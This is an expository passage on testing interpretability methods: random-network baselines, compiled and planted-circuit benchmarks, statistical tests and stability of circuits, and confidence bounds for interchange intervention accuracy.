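To measure how often a tool errs, researchers need networks for which they already know the right answer, and they rarely know it for a trained language model. They therefore test their tools on untrained networks and on networks they have built to run a known algorithm. For ordinary models, they can at least use statistics to estimate how much a score or a circuit might change with different data.

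### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, got a similar result from a BERT model with random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

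Some of those correlations may be accidents, since testing 100 unrelated components at this threshold gives about five false positives. The probe probably succeeded because even a random network produces different activations for "wonderful" and "terrible", which lets a probe learn which words go with which label. The activations therefore encode sentiment even though training did not put it there.

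Méloux and colleagues propose comparing every finding with what the same method finds in randomised networks:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score T, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Give the network random weights, apply the method again and record the new score. Do this B times.
3. Compute p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

The comparison used 20 random networks, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer therefore passes at the 0.05 threshold only if its probe beats all 20.

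On 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer passed the new test. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers passed. A third experiment used probes on the language model Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. This time the random versions kept the trained token vectors, so the test measured only what the later layers added, and the final layers passed.

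Failing this test is weak evidence that a model lacks a variable. The scores for sentiment rose in BERT's later layers, and the test has little power with only 20 random networks. Correcting for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239. Passing is also limited evidence, because it shows only that training made the property easier to decode. Méloux and colleagues call the test "a very low bar" because it doesn't address their main concern, that several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network.

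Other tools can also give misleading results on random networks, as the flexible alignment maps did. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the features. In the larger models, it scored about as well on features from random networks as on those from trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance in a control where the trained model received a new random vector for every token, even for repeated tokens.

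The control suggests that an autoencoder can find features in a random transformer because the transformer still gives each token a recognisable activation. A label such as "the word 'river'" is then accurate, but it describes the input. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, while in random models most features continued to respond to one token or a few.

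### Networks with a known algorithm

Random networks can reveal false positives, but researchers also need to know how often a tool misses an algorithm that is present. They can check this on a network with a known algorithm, such as the hand-built equality network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) made such networks easier to produce by compiling short programs into transformer weights.

One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "xacx", it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP first computes the variable is_x, which is 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages it. The compiler reserves a separate direction in the residual stream for each variable, so researchers know in advance what a correct patch should do. Copying is_x at the last position from "xaca" into "xacx" should change the final output from 1/2 to 1/4.

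Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover a Tracr transformer's program from its weights. The model reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs behaved like the originals. So in roughly 40% of cases, its program behaved like the original but differed from it. Some of these differences may be trivial, but others may mean that the program's intermediate variables are not the network's.

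Tracr's networks are also unusually tidy. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of the networks' weights and activations are zero and that variables never share directions. They therefore used interchange intervention training to plant algorithms in transformers. This method fixes the place for each variable and adjusts the network's weights until swaps there produce the answers the algorithm predicts, whereas DAS keeps the network fixed and searches for a variable's directions.

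Even perfect results on those swaps leave a gap. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and a network adds the outputs of three components:

A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x

The hypothesis is that A carries out the whole algorithm. With x = 1 as the base and x = 4 as the source, swapping A changes the output from 5 to 14, as predicted. But swapping B, which has no role in the algorithm, changes the output to 8. Gupta and colleagues therefore penalized any change in the output when they swapped a component outside the planted circuit. Without the penalty, some of these components had large effects.

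Their benchmark contains 86 planted networks, and they used 16 of them to compare tools that search for circuits. One tool, ACDC, tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effect of patching every connection from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. ACDC clearly beat a method that selects whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). Plain EAP did poorly, but EAP-IG, which averages the gradients over several steps between the two inputs used for patching, was competitive with ACDC.

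These networks are more realistic than Tracr's. When Gupta and colleagues removed the parts that ACDC had rejected, the resulting changes in accuracy resembled those in naturally trained networks more closely than Tracr's did. But these networks are probably still easier cases than language models. Each performs a single task, so it has few variables to pack together, and training assigned those variables to whole heads or MLPs. The penalty also discourages backups like the eight in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Because the networks were trained to pass interchange tests, they can't be used to measure how often such tests reject a true hypothesis about an ordinary network.

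### Formal tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit alone and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of all inputs, give or take ten percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
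- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should usually matter more than removing an extra connection added at random.

The tests covered two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. Those four circuits perform indirect object identification (IOI), induction, completing Python documentation, and predicting a year later than the one in the prompt.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
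|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that failed every test still reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the network. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the IOI circuit, and about half from the circuit for years, with little loss.

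The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse and ignores by how much. A circuit therefore fails if its logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt, but can pass if its logit difference is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. In all three tests, a circuit passes unless the data provide strong evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the first two tests pass a bad circuit.

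### Circuits that change with the data

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure, and that small changes in procedure could alter the scores considerably.

A search may find a different circuit when the sample of prompts changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled each dataset 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.561 across three tasks and three models. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues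 tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

The instability arises partly because a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half its mean, and with EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. Small changes in the averages determine which borderline connections enter the circuit. The index counts weak and strong connections equally, so the strong ones could stay the same while weaker ones change.

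Better estimates remove some of this variation. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in that step. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps and then stays the same, while the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. Their method correctly gives the activation's contribution as 2, while EAP-IG gives 1. When they resampled the data, the circuits found by their method overlapped with each other at least as much as those found by EAP-IG.

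Other variation reflects real differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence in a verb-agreement task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups that matched different sentence templates and shared almost no connections. A circuit averaged over both groups could look stable without describing how the model handles either group of sentences.

Extreme scores on single prompts are often a less serious problem. Researchers commonly divide the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect, so a perfect score is 1. If the circuit's effect is 0.77 and the model's is 0.80, the score is 0.96. If they are 0.05 and 0.02, the score is 2.5, even though the difference is 0.03 in both cases. Wu and colleagues attribute the most extreme scores largely to cases where the full model's effect is small.

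### An error margin for IIA

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measured on a sample of swaps needs an error margin. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives one for any score that averages n independent tests with results between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is no further from the measured one than

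√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

In practice, researchers often look at the results as they arrive and stop when the score seems good enough. This gives luck more chances to mislead them. To allow for it, Asiaee replaces δ in the formula with

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These values add up to δ over all possible n, so the margin remains valid however often the researcher looks.

Suppose 80 of 100 swaps give the predicted answer, and we want 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05:

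| Procedure | Margin | Interval for IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Fix 100 swaps in advance | ±0.136 | 66.4% to 93.6% |
| Check after every swap | ±0.259 | 54.1% to 100% |

Both intervals exclude 50%, the baseline for a place with no effect. But if the researcher had tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and reported the best, they would have needed to divide δ by 144, which would widen the first margin to ±0.208. Asiaee also describes intervals that shrink faster when results vary little. With these, 102 tests were enough to show that a 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right name in the IOI task. The simpler formula required 1,875 tests.

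The "true average" is the average over all the swaps the researcher might have sampled. If four in five of those swaps are uninformative, a false hypothesis can still score 80%. With 10,000 swaps and the same score, the fixed margin shrinks to ±0.014, giving an interval of 78.6% to 81.4%. The extra swaps make the estimate more precise but don't reveal that the hypothesis is false. They also wouldn't reveal that a location holds x1 and x2 without the result of comparing them.

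An experiment by Asiaee shows how much the choice of swaps can affect the result. A simplified image classifier kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Its answers matched the original's in 99.0% of tests when each of these neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Each figure is a sound estimate for the swap probability used.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a systematic way to choose swaps. The method repeatedly runs an intervention on which the rival accounts disagree and discards the accounts that the result contradicts. It stops when the remaining accounts agree on every permitted intervention. If the true account was on the original list, the remaining accounts correctly predict the result of every permitted intervention. In tests on image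 classifiers, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

The guarantee holds only if the true account is among the candidates. Some networks bypassed a unit that every candidate account relied on, so guarantees about interventions on that unit could be wrong without warning. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random refuted 69% of them, so it is worth running some tests not designed around the known candidates.

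### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

A larger sample cannot turn a correlation into evidence of a cause. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classify claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher rung. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

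| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |
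| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this prompt, which it answered? | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

Probe accuracy and feature labels belong on the first rung, and the average effects of erasure and patching belong on the second. Different effects on individual prompts can produce the same average. For example, a patch that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points may have turned answers into refusals on 10% of prompts, or it may have done so on 30% and turned refusals into answers on another 20%.

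A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about a specific patch by running the network on the same prompt with and without it. The rest of the computation is fixed, so the comparison shows exactly what the patch does on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims of this kind. It is much harder to establish what the model would have done if it had not judged a request harmful. The researcher would need to know which change to the activations alters that judgement and nothing else, and that requires the right alignment map.

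In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". They treated it as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim, but some researchers use it only to mean that a probe can decode the property. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch between claims and evidence to the field's unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.
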